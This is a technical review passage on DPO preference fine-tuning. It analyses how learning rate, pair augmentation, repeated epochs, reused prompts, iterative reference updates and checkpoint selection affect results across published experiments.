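The learning rate may be the most neglected condition. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the dataset behind Olmo 3's direct-answer model. They varied only the learning rate and beta. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst combinations were 295 Elo points apart, so the best would win about 85% of comparisons with the worst. The best combination was 176 points above the SFT model, so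 the worst was roughly 120 points below it. Depending on these two settings, a developer could have judged the same dataset excellent or damaging.

The best settings also changed with the dataset. When Mahadik and colleagues switched to UltraFeedback, the models with 4 billion parameters or more worked best with a higher learning rate. For the two largest, the combination of settings that had been best on the first dataset was the worst of the nine tried on the second. A run on UltraFeedback took about 480 steps instead of 2,000, and a shorter run plausibly needs larger steps to change the model as much. This explanation is a guess, because the datasets also differ in content and each combination was run with only one random seed. But it suggests that the peak of a size curve measured at a single learning rate could be in the wrong place. It also weakens comparisons between datasets at fixed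 settings, including the one by Djuhera and colleagues.

A fair comparison of dataset sizes would therefore require retuning the learning rate at each size, which takes a lot of compute. Partial runs can reduce the compute needed, because the ranking of settings after about 30% of training already resembled the final one. Rank correlations between the two ranged from 0.63 to 0.90 and were lowest for the largest model. Held-out loss would be a poor basis for choosing settings, since the settings with the lowest loss gave the worst chat scores for the smallest model.

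## Does making more pairs from the same prompts help?

New prompts take effort to find, but a model can write another answer to an old prompt in seconds. Many developers therefore enlarge a preference dataset by augmentation, which means sampling extra responses to the prompts they already have or recombining existing responses into new pairs. These pairs usually help less than pairs from new prompts, and in several experiments they have not helped at all.

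### The sonnet experiment

The most discouraging result comes from *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, in which Feng and Yang trained GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to continue Shakespeare's sonnets. Each prompt was the first three lines of a sonnet, the chosen response was the remaining 11 lines, and the rejected response was a continuation written by the model. The model wrote ten continuations per prompt, and Feng and Yang discarded those that were degenerate or nearly identical to the original.

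They built three sets of pairs. For the first, they ran SFT on all 131 training sonnets and made pairs from the same sonnets, with the lowest-scoring remaining candidate as the rejected response. For the second, they ran SFT on half of the sonnets and made pairs from the other half, which the model had not seen. The third, augmented set used the same prompts as the second but took five rejected responses for each.

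The score in all cases was chrF, which measures how many short runs of characters two texts share, using runs of one to six characters in its standard version. For example, "lips" and "lids" share one of their three two-character runs. The score is $5PR/(4P+R)$, where $P$ is the percentage of the generated text's runs that also occur in the original, and $R$ is the percentage of the original's runs that also occur in the generated text. This formula gives $R$ more weight. A good continuation in different words scores poorly, so chrF measures resemblance to Shakespeare's lines more than quality.

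| Source of the pairs | Pairs | SFT score | Best DPO score | Gain | Best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnets used in SFT | 97 | 41.75 | 41.94 | +0.19 | 2 |
| Unseen sonnets | 65 | 41.46 | 41.74 | +0.28 | 4 |
| Same unseen sonnets, five rejected responses each | 325 | 41.46 | 41.46 | 0 | 0 |

Epoch 0 is the SFT model, so no checkpoint from the augmented run beat its starting point. Feng and Yang call this a collapse and blame the narrow set of prompts, which the model saw repeatedly with slightly different rejected responses. But they show no training curve, final score or sample text from the run, so the damage could be anything from a slight dip to incoherent text.

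### Was repetition the cause?

At a batch size of 8, eight epochs take about 72 steps on the 65 pairs and 328 steps on the 325 pairs. The augmented run also uses each of Shakespeare's continuations 40 times instead of 8, because each one is the chosen response in five pairs. The comparison therefore changes the number of pairs, the length of training and the amount of repetition together.

Even so, longer training and more repetition are unlikely to explain the whole result. One epoch on the augmented set takes 41 steps and shows each original five times. The best checkpoint on the 65 pairs came after about 36 steps, when the model had seen each original four times. The two models had by then trained for about as long on the same originals, but one had gained 0.28 points and the other nothing.

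However, the two sets also differed in how their rejected responses were chosen. For the 65 pairs, Feng and Yang rejected the candidate least like the original, but for the augmented set they rejected the five most like it. Pairs of similar texts offer a weaker contrast, and training on them can also make the model less likely to produce the chosen response.

Chance could also explain the difference. Feng and Yang sampled text from their best SFT model with 20 random seeds, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.28, as large as the biggest gain in the table. The table seems to report single runs, because it gives that model a score of 41.75, while its average over the 20 seeds was 41.86. If DPO changed nothing and the scores of eight checkpoints varied this much at random, the best of the eight would still beat the SFT model by about 0.4 points on average, which is more than either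 reported gain. The SFT model would outscore all eight one time in nine. The results are therefore only weak evidence that DPO did harm in the augmented run or helped in the other two.

SFT on all 131 sonnets scored 41.75, while SFT on half of them followed by DPO on the other half scored 41.74, so the second half helped about as much in either stage.

The loss is also a problem, because the formula that Feng and Yang print compares the probabilities of the two responses directly, without a reference model. If their code does the same, the margin doesn't start at zero. Suppose the model assigns Shakespeare's lines a log-probability 50 nats lower than its own lines. With beta at 0.2, the sigmoid factor that scales the gradient then starts at almost 1 instead of 0.5. It would stay near 1 for every such pair until Shakespeare's lines were nearly as likely as the model's, and the loss would not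 measure how far the model had moved from its starting point.

A better test would train on the 65 pairs for 40 epochs. This would match the augmented run in the number of steps and in repetitions of each original, so the two runs would differ only in their rejected responses. Nobody appears to have run this test.

### Six pairs from four responses

Larger experiments give a more reliable answer. Tulu 3 recombined the four responses to each of UltraFeedback's roughly 64,000 prompts into datasets of 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs. The largest included nearly all six possible pairs per prompt, but the model trained on it performed about as well on average as the one trained on the smallest. Scores on a reading test, a mathematics test and AlpacaEval fell slightly as the number of pairs grew. Adding unique prompts had raised scores in the same project.

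Some arithmetic makes this less surprising. Each pair pushes the model along the difference between two gradients, and for three responses A, B and C,

$$g_A-g_C=(g_A-g_B)+(g_B-g_C).$$

The pair A and C therefore adds no direction that the other two pairs lack. Likewise, four responses form six pairs but only three independent comparisons. In UltraFeedback, the extra labels add no information either, because all six labels follow from the four scores. If people judged each pair separately, the extra labels could average out some mistakes.

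Sampling new rejected responses does add information, but with diminishing returns. Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem, in which they interview several people from each household. Applied to $n$ prompts with $k$ pairs each, it gives an effective number of pairs of

$$\frac{nk}{1+(k-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the pushes from two pairs with the same prompt. If the pairs share a chosen response, and the gradients of the responses vary independently and by equal amounts, $\rho$ is 0.5. The 325 sonnet pairs would then be worth about 108 pairs with separate prompts, and no number of extra rejected responses could raise that above 130. The real figure is probably lower, since answers to the same prompt have more in common than this assumes.

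On this account, augmentation should help a little or at worst have no effect. The slight declines in Tulu 3 may have come from longer training, because at a fixed batch size and number of epochs, the largest dataset takes six times as many steps as the smallest.

The Ling Team at Ant Group tried new samples instead of recombination. Its models, described in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), have 16.8 billion and 290 billion parameters and use only a fraction of them for each token. The team sampled more responses to existing prompts at different temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is) and added them to the dataset. Performance declined slightly, and the team advises developers to look for diverse, unique prompts instead. It gives no figures for this trial, and it compared the enlarged dataset only with the original, not with one that had gained new prompts. The trial is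 therefore better evidence that more responses to the same prompts didn't help than that new prompts would have.

Several pairs per prompt need not make training unstable. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes DPO on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using three pairs per prompt that share one chosen response. With beta at 0.05, the only problem arose when the 70-billion-parameter model trained on preferences for self-expression values. It began to end its answers by counting upwards or repeating itself. Raising beta to 0.2 fixed this without changing how the pairs were built. The learning rate was also high, at 20 times the rate for Olmo 3's direct-answer model. Repeated prompts may have contributed to the collapse, but they were not enough to cause it in the other runs.

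### Fewer prompts with more responses

One large comparison favoured extra responses. Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, asked how best to allocate a fixed number of annotations. They took prompts from the Anthropic dialogues, which come with two responses each, and added two more from other language models. A reward model ranked all the responses, and a second reward model scored the trained models. Every run lasted 4,000 steps, regardless of the data.

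The table shows results for a budget of 48,000 scored responses. The ranking method, PRO, learns from the whole ranking and includes an SFT term on the top response.

| Model and method | 24,000 prompts, 2 responses | 16,000 prompts, 3 responses | 12,000 prompts, 4 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, ranking | 53.8 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| OPT-1.3B, SFT | 52.6 | 54.2 | 55.1 |
| LLaMA-7B, ranking | 55.2 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
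| LLaMA-7B, SFT | 54.6 | 55.5 | 56.1 |

In every row, the setting with the fewest prompts and the most responses per prompt scored best. Song and colleagues suggest that a few prompts are enough to bring out abilities the model already has, and that more responses per prompt give it a clearer signal.

SFT uses only the top-ranked response, yet it gained 2.4 points on the smaller model and 1.5 on the larger, compared with 1.5 and 2.3 for the ranking method. Since the reward model ranked all the responses again, prompts with four responses usually had a better top response than prompts with two. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from better examples rather than more comparisons. In Tulu 3, the best of the four responses stayed the same however many pairs the developers made, so recombining them brought no such improvement. Song and colleagues also did not test DPO, and neither of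 their methods uses a reference model.

### More samples but one pair per prompt

If better responses are what matters, a developer can sample many responses per prompt and still keep only one pair. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this with DPO. A reward model scored each model's own answers to the UltraFeedback prompts, and the usual method took the highest-scoring answer as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected response. All runs used one epoch and a batch size of 128, so changing the number of samples did not change the number of prompts, pairs or training steps.

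The next table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after DPO. Its win rate before DPO was 23.8%. The middle column gives the expected position of the worst sample if the reward scores follow a normal distribution.

| Samples per prompt | Worst sample, in standard deviations below the mean | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 31.9% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 1.9 | 46.9% |
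| 60 | 2.3 | 43.0% |
| 400 | 3.0 | 42.0% |

Going from two samples per prompt to five raised the win rate by more than 13 points. Going beyond 20 lowered it, although the chosen responses kept getting better. To find out why, Xiao and colleagues computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores for each prompt. They selected the best and worst samples and those nearest to $\mu$, $\mu\pm\sigma$ and $\mu\pm2\sigma$, then trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairs. They did this for four starting models with 200 samples per prompt, and repeated part of it with 400. These are the win rates with 400.

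| Rejected response | Chosen: best of 400 | Chosen: nearest to μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 400 | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| Nearest to μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| Nearest to μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Nearest to μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| Nearest to μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| Nearest to μ + 2σ | 28.4% | Not applicable |

Their rule is to choose a response at $\mu+2\sigma$ or above and reject one near $\mu-2\sigma$. The rejected response matters more here than the chosen one. Rejecting a response at $\mu-2\sigma$ instead of the worst one added 7 points when the chosen response was the best one, and 11 when it was at $\mu+2\sigma$. But the rejected response doesn't have to be at exactly $\mu-2\sigma$. With the best response as chosen, rejected responses anywhere from $\mu$ to $\mu-2\sigma$ gave results within a point of each other, a gap too small to trust on a test of 805 questions. Results were clearly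 worse only when the rejected response was the very worst or nearly as good as the chosen one.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the harm from the worst answers to overfitting. Pairing the best answer with the worst gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. They argue that a very large gap in reward saturates the DPO loss, but the loss does not use the reward model's scores, so the gap cannot saturate it directly. More likely, the worst of 400 answers has an obvious fault, and a model can learn to avoid that fault without learning much about good answers.

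They also suggest a simpler method for anyone who cannot generate enough samples to estimate a distribution. It uses the worst of five random samples as the rejected response and the best of as many samples as possible as the chosen one. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$. For normally distributed scores, it is expected to fall at about $\mu-1.2\sigma$, but the table suggests that the difference hardly matters. With this method, win rates generally rose for all four starting models as the pool grew from 5 to 200 samples, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 100.

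These gains take a lot of computation, since drawing 400 samples for each of 60,000 prompts means generating and scoring 24 million responses. With the best answer as the chosen response, the win rate rose from 45.2% with five samples to 49.1% with 400. Meng and colleagues had already reported 48.2% for DPO with five samples on the same starting model, so the improvement could be as small as 0.9 points. The method also depends on a good reward model, because the top-scoring response in a larger pool is more likely to be there because of a scoring error.

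Current recipes tend to use small pools. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese model family, describes sampling four responses per prompt, scoring them with another model, and pairing the highest with the lowest. The recipe allowed a second rejected response only when scores tied, and it dropped any pair in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. The worst of four samples is usually only about one standard deviation below the mean, so this recipe stays well away from the extremes that hurt Xiao and colleagues' models.

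Another plausible reason the augmented sonnets failed is the choice of rejected response. Feng and Yang's five highest-scoring candidates resemble the rejected responses above the mean in the second table, which did badly because they were too close to the chosen ones. The comparison is loose because chrF measures overlap rather than quality.

### Hundreds of comparisons from seven texts

The strongest case for augmentation is DITTO, a method for teaching a model one person's style. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, gave a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model just seven texts by an author, each with a prompt. The method works as follows:

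1. A short round of SFT on the seven texts produces the starting model, which also serves as the fixed reference.
2. The model writes ten answers to each of the seven prompts. The method treats the author's text as better than any of them, so nobody has to label anything.
3. The model trains with DPO for ten steps on these comparisons.
4. The updated model writes ten new answers to each prompt, and the cycle repeats until it has trained for 40 steps.

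In each batch of about 24 pairs, 70% compare the author's text with the newest answers and 20% compare it with older ones. The remaining 10% rank a later version's answer above an earlier version's, assuming that the model is improving. Each of the author's texts appears about 120 times over a full run, three times as often as each original did in the augmented sonnet run.

DITTO repeats a few prompts many times yet did better than SFT, which suggests that such repetition is not enough to ruin a model. Shaikh and colleagues tested both methods on two collections of writing, with ten authors in each, and GPT-4 judged which of two texts sounded more like the author. Averaged over comparisons with the other methods, DITTO won 71.7% on emails and blog posts and 82.5% on news articles, while SFT won 56.8% and 73.9%. In a blind study with 16 people who had each supplied four emails, DITTO won 68.8%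 of comparisons and SFT 55.5%.

Shaikh and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time, using the emails and blog posts.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 70.1% |
| No comparisons between model versions | 68.1% |
| No comparisons with older answers | 63.6% |
| All rejected answers sampled at the start | 57.3% |
| Reference model updated every round | 45.8% |

Sampling everything at the start, which turns DITTO into ordinary augmentation, lowered its performance by nearly 13 points. When the rejected answers are fixed, training can shift probability from them to answers that appear in no pair. If the model begins to favour a bad answer of this kind, new samples will probably include it, and the next round of training will make it less likely.

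New samples also change the balance of the updates. For answers drawn from the current model,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0,$$

because the probabilities of all possible answers must always add up to one. When the pairs have equal weights, the pushes against many fresh answers therefore cancel on average, leaving mainly the push towards the author's text. Once the model has moved, the pushes against old answers no longer cancel. They keep driving it away from where it used to be. In practice the cancellation is only approximate, since DITTO reuses each set of answers for ten steps and the sigmoid factor gives more weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly. Old answers are not useless either, as the loss of 6.5 points without them shows. They may help by reminding the model of mistakes it has already left behind.

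Updating the reference model did the most harm. Each update resets every margin to zero, so the loss no longer reflects how far the model has already moved.

| | Augmented sonnets | DITTO |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 124 million parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| Unique prompts | 65 | 7 |
| Distinct rejected responses to those prompts | 325 | About 280 |
| Times the model sees each chosen response | 40 | About 120 |
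| Steps | 328 | 40 |
| New samples during training | None | Every 10 steps |
| Measure of success | Shared characters with the original | Similarity of style |

Resampling is the only difference in this table that has been tested in isolation, and only within DITTO. Model size and the shorter training may matter just as much. The measures also differ. A model that had learned Shakespeare's manner perfectly could still get a poor chrF score if it wrote its own lines.

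DITTO's performance levelled off with more than ten samples per text and declined after more than six rounds of resampling, which Shaikh and colleagues attributed to overfitting. The trained models also lost some general ability and often refused to write programs. This is tolerable for a personal writing assistant, because the developer can switch off the adapter weights for other tasks, but that isn't an option for a general-purpose model.

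The seven texts also contain information that a model's own samples lack. One of the researchers labelled 500 pairs of answers from the original Mistral model by personal taste. DPO on all 500 pairs did not match DITTO with four of the researcher's own texts, because none of the answers came close to what the researcher would write. The test covered one person, but its result fits the other experiments in which better-chosen responses mattered more than additional pairs.

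### Putting all the responses into one loss

A developer who has several scored responses per prompt can also replace the pairs with a loss that takes the whole group at once. In Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, the method (MPO) splits the responses into a chosen set $C$ and a rejected set $R$, for example those above and below the average score. The loss for one prompt is

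$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}}=-\log\frac{\sum_{y\in C}e^{\beta s(y)}}{\sum_{y\in C\cup R}e^{\beta s(y)}},\qquad s(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

With one response in each set, this is the ordinary DPO loss. When a prompt has one chosen and five rejected responses, splitting them into five separate pairs pushes the chosen response up with a weight of $\beta/2$ per pair at the start of training, or $2.5\beta$ over an epoch. Under the group loss the total is $5\beta/6$, a third as much, and the five rejected responses share a downward push of the same total size. The extra responses still inform the update, but the model doesn't train on the same chosen text five times.

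Gupta and colleagues argue that running DPO on every possible pair takes a lot of computation and may be unstable. They report length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 up to about 17.5% better than the strongest earlier method. A weighted version gives more influence to responses whose scores are far from the average. Despite the apparent contradiction, this is compatible with Xiao and colleagues' warning about extremes when the groups are small, because the worst of four or five responses is rarely extreme.

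Other losses need more detailed information. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) extends reward-model score matching, which the distillation loss of Fisch and colleagues also uses, to any number of responses per prompt. This makes it more dependent on accurate scores. The Plackett–Luce loss doesn't need scores, but it needs a full ranking of the responses, including the middling ones that judges find hard to place.

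None of this guarantees stable training. The MPO loss depends only on the chosen set's total, so it can approach zero while one chosen response becomes more likely and the others less likely. Like the DPO loss, it has no finite optimum when the labels are consistent. In *ECHO*, most of the driving models collapsed after training on whole ranked lists.

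## What happens when the same pairs or prompts are used again?

Few DPO runs use entirely new data at every step. A run of several epochs repeats its pairs exactly. Many developers take their DPO prompts from the SFT data, and in iterative DPO the updated model writes new answers to prompts from earlier rounds. These practices carry different risks because, unlike a repeated pair, a new answer to an old prompt adds information.

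### Several epochs over the same pairs

The most direct test of repetition is in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which compares several settings of length-normalised DPO on UltraFeedback. All runs started from the same early SFT checkpoint and used 32 pairs per batch. The table sorts them by the learning rate summed over all steps, scaled so that the one-epoch run totals 1. This assumes that every run used the same type of schedule.

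| Peak learning rate | Beta | Epochs | Summed learning rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | – | 0 | 55.7 |
| 0.0000001 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 56.1 |
| 0.0000005 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 57.3 |
| 0.0000005 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 46.8 |
| 0.0000005 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 53.4 |
| 0.0000005 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 55.2 |
| 0.0000005 | 15 | 3 | 3 | 55.7 |

With the learning rate and beta unchanged, going from one epoch to three lowered the score from 57.3 to 53.4, which is worse than without DPO. But three epochs at a fifth of the learning rate gave 56.1, so training on every pair three times is not harmful in itself. In the runs with beta at 5, the score seems to depend on the total amount of training, rising and then falling as it increases. Three epochs at a third of the original rate would match the one-epoch run's total and isolate the effect of repetition, but Lambert and colleagues report no such run.

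Raising beta also limited the damage from training for three epochs. At a beta of 15, however, the model scored exactly what it had scored before DPO, so the higher beta had removed the benefit along with the harm. The final Tulu 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters trained for one epoch.

The earlier *Zephyr* (2023) describes a 7-billion-parameter chat model, also trained on UltraFeedback, that performed best on two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, after one epoch of SFT and three of DPO. This was despite what looks like severe overfitting, since the model ranked its training pairs almost perfectly after a single epoch of DPO. Longer DPO made the model worse when SFT had lasted more than one epoch, as the squeezing account would predict.

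The two results conflict less than they seem to. The Tulu 3 average covers mathematics, coding, knowledge and safety as well as chat, and a model can improve at chat while it gets worse at the rest. Training for three epochs may also have been too short to show the decline. When Barla and colleagues ran DPO on UltraFeedback from a Zephyr SFT model, the model's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped considerably. They saw the same pattern with their other starting models.

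On some tasks the useful number of epochs is higher still. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) trained two 14-billion-parameter models on pairs of their own forecasts, ranked by what later happened. Accuracy levelled off at the fifth epoch for Phi-4 and at the fourth for DeepSeek-R1. The small sonnet model in the previous section also did best at its fourth epoch when trained on 65 pairs, though the gain was within the noise. Among current recipes, the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* uses two epochs and Olmo 3 uses one. An epoch count is hard to interpret without knowing the learning rate, beta and dataset size.

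Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, found almost no change in win rate over three epochs. Their method adds a written explanation to each pair and trains the model to produce it as well as to rank the responses. With brief, general explanations, the model won 76%, 75% and 74% of comparisons with a DPO model after one, two and three epochs. With detailed explanations, it won 74%, 71% and 74%. The error on each figure is up to 3 points, so neither series shows a clear change. Just and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned the preferences in the first epoch.

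However, this provides little evidence about standard DPO. Training on the explanations is a form of imitation, and it may have stabilised the model as an added SFT term does. The opponent was also a DPO model, not the SFT model, so if it trained for the same number of epochs, both could have got worse together without changing the win rate.

### Why a second pass differs from new pairs

A second epoch gives wrong labels more influence. Suppose a fifth of the labels are wrong, and the model has learned the general pattern after one epoch. Beta times the margin might then be 3 on the correctly labelled pairs and −1 on the mislabelled ones. The sigmoid factor would be 0.05 for the correctly labelled pairs and 0.73 for the mislabelled ones, so the mislabelled fifth would supply about 80% of the total weight in the gradient.

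New pairs would have much the same weights at this point, since a fifth of their labels would also be wrong. But random errors in new pairs push the model in different directions and partly cancel, while a second pass over the same pairs repeats the same errors, and the model eventually fits them. Zephyr's near-perfect training accuracy implies that the model had fitted most of the wrong labels in its data. Its chat scores still held up, so fitting a wrong label does not necessarily worsen a model's answers to other prompts.

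Performance can decline even without repetition, as the early peaks in the 2024 over-optimisation study by Rafailov and colleagues showed. A developer who switches from three epochs to one avoids repeating errors in the data but can still overtrain the model.

### Prompts that the model saw during SFT

Lambert and colleagues also tested whether DPO should avoid prompts from the SFT stage. They compared 100,000 prompts used in SFT with unused prompts from the same public datasets. The unused prompts gave a slightly higher average score. This comparison is cleaner than most because the two sets came from the same sources and differed mainly in whether the model had seen them.

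The best mix still combined prompts that the SFT stage had used with unused ones. About 134,000 of the 271,000 pairs (49%) for the 8-billion-parameter model used prompts from the SFT stage, and the share was 40% for the 70-billion-parameter model. The advantage of unused prompts did not hold for every source. With prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, adding only those that SFT had used gave an average score of 62.3, while adding both used and unused ones gave 61.6. All 14 mixes in that comparison scored between 60.5 and 62.3, so a gap of 0.7 points could easily be chance.

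In this pipeline, up to four models wrote new responses to each reused prompt and GPT-4o rated them, so the pairs still contained information that SFT had not provided. Many research set-ups reuse much more. Just and colleagues, for example, ran SFT on the chosen responses and then DPO on pairs containing those same responses. This kind of SFT makes both responses in a pair more likely to lose probability during DPO. The Tulu 3 comparison is not evidence that this heavier reuse is equally harmless.

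The small gap is fairly good news for a developer with a limited supply of prompts. Discarding all the SFT prompts would have removed half of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model's pairs, for an improvement in quality that the experiment could barely detect.

### New answers to old prompts

In iterative DPO, the current model writes several answers to each training prompt, a judge or reward model turns them into pairs, and the model trains on those pairs. The updated model then answers the same prompts again. Unlike another epoch over old pairs, each round uses the model's current answers and can correct bad ones that appeared in no earlier pair, as in DITTO.

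Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *D2PO*, measured the benefit of fresh responses on four artificial tasks with exact scores. Standard DPO trained on a fixed set of 50,000 pairs. The alternative used the same 50,000 preferences to train a reward model, which labelled fresh responses from the language model throughout DPO training. Fresh responses gave better results on all four tasks. On the task of fitting as many different nouns as possible into a short text, the average score rose from 12 to 33.2. On arithmetic, where a perfect solution scores 0, it rose from −17.1 to −3.5. The models had only 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and these tasks are much easier to score than conversation.

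Fresh responses can also be used more than once. In another set-up, where every label came from the true scoring rule and new labels were scarce, Singhal and colleagues tuned the number of passes over each new batch and settled on four. They also found that a reward model must itself be trained on new labels to judge the responses of a model that keeps changing. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that the gains shrink with each round.

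The other danger lies in the reference model. Most iterative recipes replace it after every round with the model that the round produced, which resets all the margins to zero. If each round reached the exact optimum for the same reward $r$, the result would be

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi_T(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{T\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

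where $\pi_0$ is the SFT model and $T$ the number of rounds. Three rounds with beta at 0.1 therefore have the same optimum as one round with beta at 0.033. The tie to the SFT model loosens with every round, although the developer never changes beta. A consistent error in the reward, such as a taste for long answers, grows in proportion to the number of rounds, just as the useful signal does. Errors that vary at random between rounds grow only with its square root.

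### Does noise build up over the rounds?

Fu and Xue (2026) argue in *TPMM-DPO* that wrong labels accumulate through the reference model. They ran three rounds of DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with 12,000 examples from the Anthropic helpfulness data and one epoch per round. In each round, the current model answered the training prompts and a reward model ranked the answers. Fu and Xue then swapped a random share of the labels.

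The proposed remedy is to build the next reference model by averaging the weights of all the models so far, in learned proportions. The table gives win rates against the SFT model, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano.

| Swapped labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, averaged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
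| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

Ordinary iterative DPO was still improving in the third round when the labels were clean, but it peaked in the second when 10% or 30% of them were swapped. At 10%, the third-round drop of 1.8 points is close to the sampling error for a test set of 1,000 prompts, but the decline is probably real because other measures fell further. For example, the win rate on UltraFeedback prompts, which were not used in training, dropped from 57.4% to 51.1% between the second and third rounds.

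The explanation that noise builds up through the reference model is less convincing. At 50% the labels are pure noise, so the build-up should be clear in this row. Yet after three rounds of random labels the win rate was 49.0%, only one point below the SFT model's 50%. (At 70% most labels are wrong, so the model is learning the opposite preference and a steady decline is to be expected.) The averaged reference also added 6.9 points when no labels were swapped, not much less than the 8.7 points it added at 10%, so its main benefit must come from something other than repairing noise. An average that includes earlier models lags behind the current one, so the loss still reflects some of the drift from previous rounds. That would be useful whatever the quality of the labels, but Fu and Xue did not test this.

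Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, show how far such drift can go when preference pairs are chosen without judging quality. They gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model a mild personality trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, effusive tone. In each later round, they used the latest model's responses as the chosen ones and the original model's as the rejected ones, which imitates users who always like the newest version best.

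When each round started from the previous round's model and used it as the new reference, the traits usually grew stronger, and in some runs they became extreme. A judge model rated most answers as coherent, but by the fourth round of one mystical run, the average sentence was very short and the text had become a string of soothing fragments. When each round restarted from the original model, using new data from the previous round's model, the traits mostly stopped growing. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset per round, and there the growth stopped after the second round.

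Restarting limits how far the model can move in total, since it can never be more than one round of training away from where it began. It also discards the progress stored in the weights, so only the new pairs carry anything forward. Roe and colleagues deliberately removed the judge that would normally reject an overdone answer, so their result shows the danger of uncorrected drift rather than what to expect from ordinary iterative DPO.

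Some developers keep each round short to limit how much the model changes. *DRIFT* (2025), a method that learns from users' complaints, continues from the previous checkpoint but trains for only one epoch per round to avoid overfitting. In the two rounds it plots for a 14-billion-parameter model, the probability of the chosen responses rose throughout and that of the rejected ones fell. Two rounds are too few to rule out a later decline, which appeared only in the third round of Fu and Xue's experiment.

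### Can early stopping prevent the damage?

If a model improves and then gets worse, the solution is to keep the best checkpoint, but identifying it is difficult. Held-out loss is the usual criterion, but in the UltraFeedback runs by Barla and colleagues, this loss could rise while the answers improved.

Held-out loss can rise even when ranking accuracy stays the same. Suppose the model ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly, with beta times the margin at 1 on those pairs and at −1 on the rest. The average loss is 0.61. If further training doubles every margin, the model still ranks 70% correctly, but the loss rises to 0.73, which is worse than the 0.69 of an untrained model. The loss rises because the model is overconfident about the pairs it gets wrong. Its written answers may still be improving, since wider margins also mean a stronger shift towards the kind of response it ranks correctly.

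Developers still use validation loss to choose checkpoints. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss generally came from the first epoch. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) trains a 32-billion-parameter model on up to 1,000 pairs for three epochs and keeps the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss. DPO is the baseline in that paper, so if this selection method yields a poor checkpoint, the method under test will look better than it should.

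Barla and colleagues argue that early stopping is not an option because nobody can monitor the quality of generated answers during training. Their own experiments suggest otherwise, since they measured a win rate after every epoch. For the 8-billion-parameter model, generating and judging answers to the 805 test prompts took about half an hour on a newer GPU and an hour and a quarter on an older one. One epoch of DPO took 3.6 hours, so checking each epoch added between a seventh and a third to the running time. Those figures are for their ensemble, which generates text more slowly than a single model. Their results rule out using the loss to decide when to stop, but using the win rate is practical, at least for models of this size.

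Testing takes longer if the peak comes early. To catch a peak a quarter of the way through the first epoch, a developer has to test at least four checkpoints per epoch, which would take two hours or more at the same speed. Using fewer prompts saves time but makes the results less precise. Near 50%, the standard error of a win rate is about 1.8 points with 805 prompts and 3.5 points with 200, and many of the declines in this section are no larger than that.

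| What to monitor | Cost per checkpoint | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | One pass over the held-out pairs | Penalises overconfidence even when answers improve |
| Log-probability of chosen responses | Almost nothing, since training computes it anyway | A fall can be harmless |
| Benchmarks with automatic checks | Generating the answers | Cover only tasks with checkable answers |
| Win rate from a judge model | Generating and judging the answers | The judge may favour length or style |

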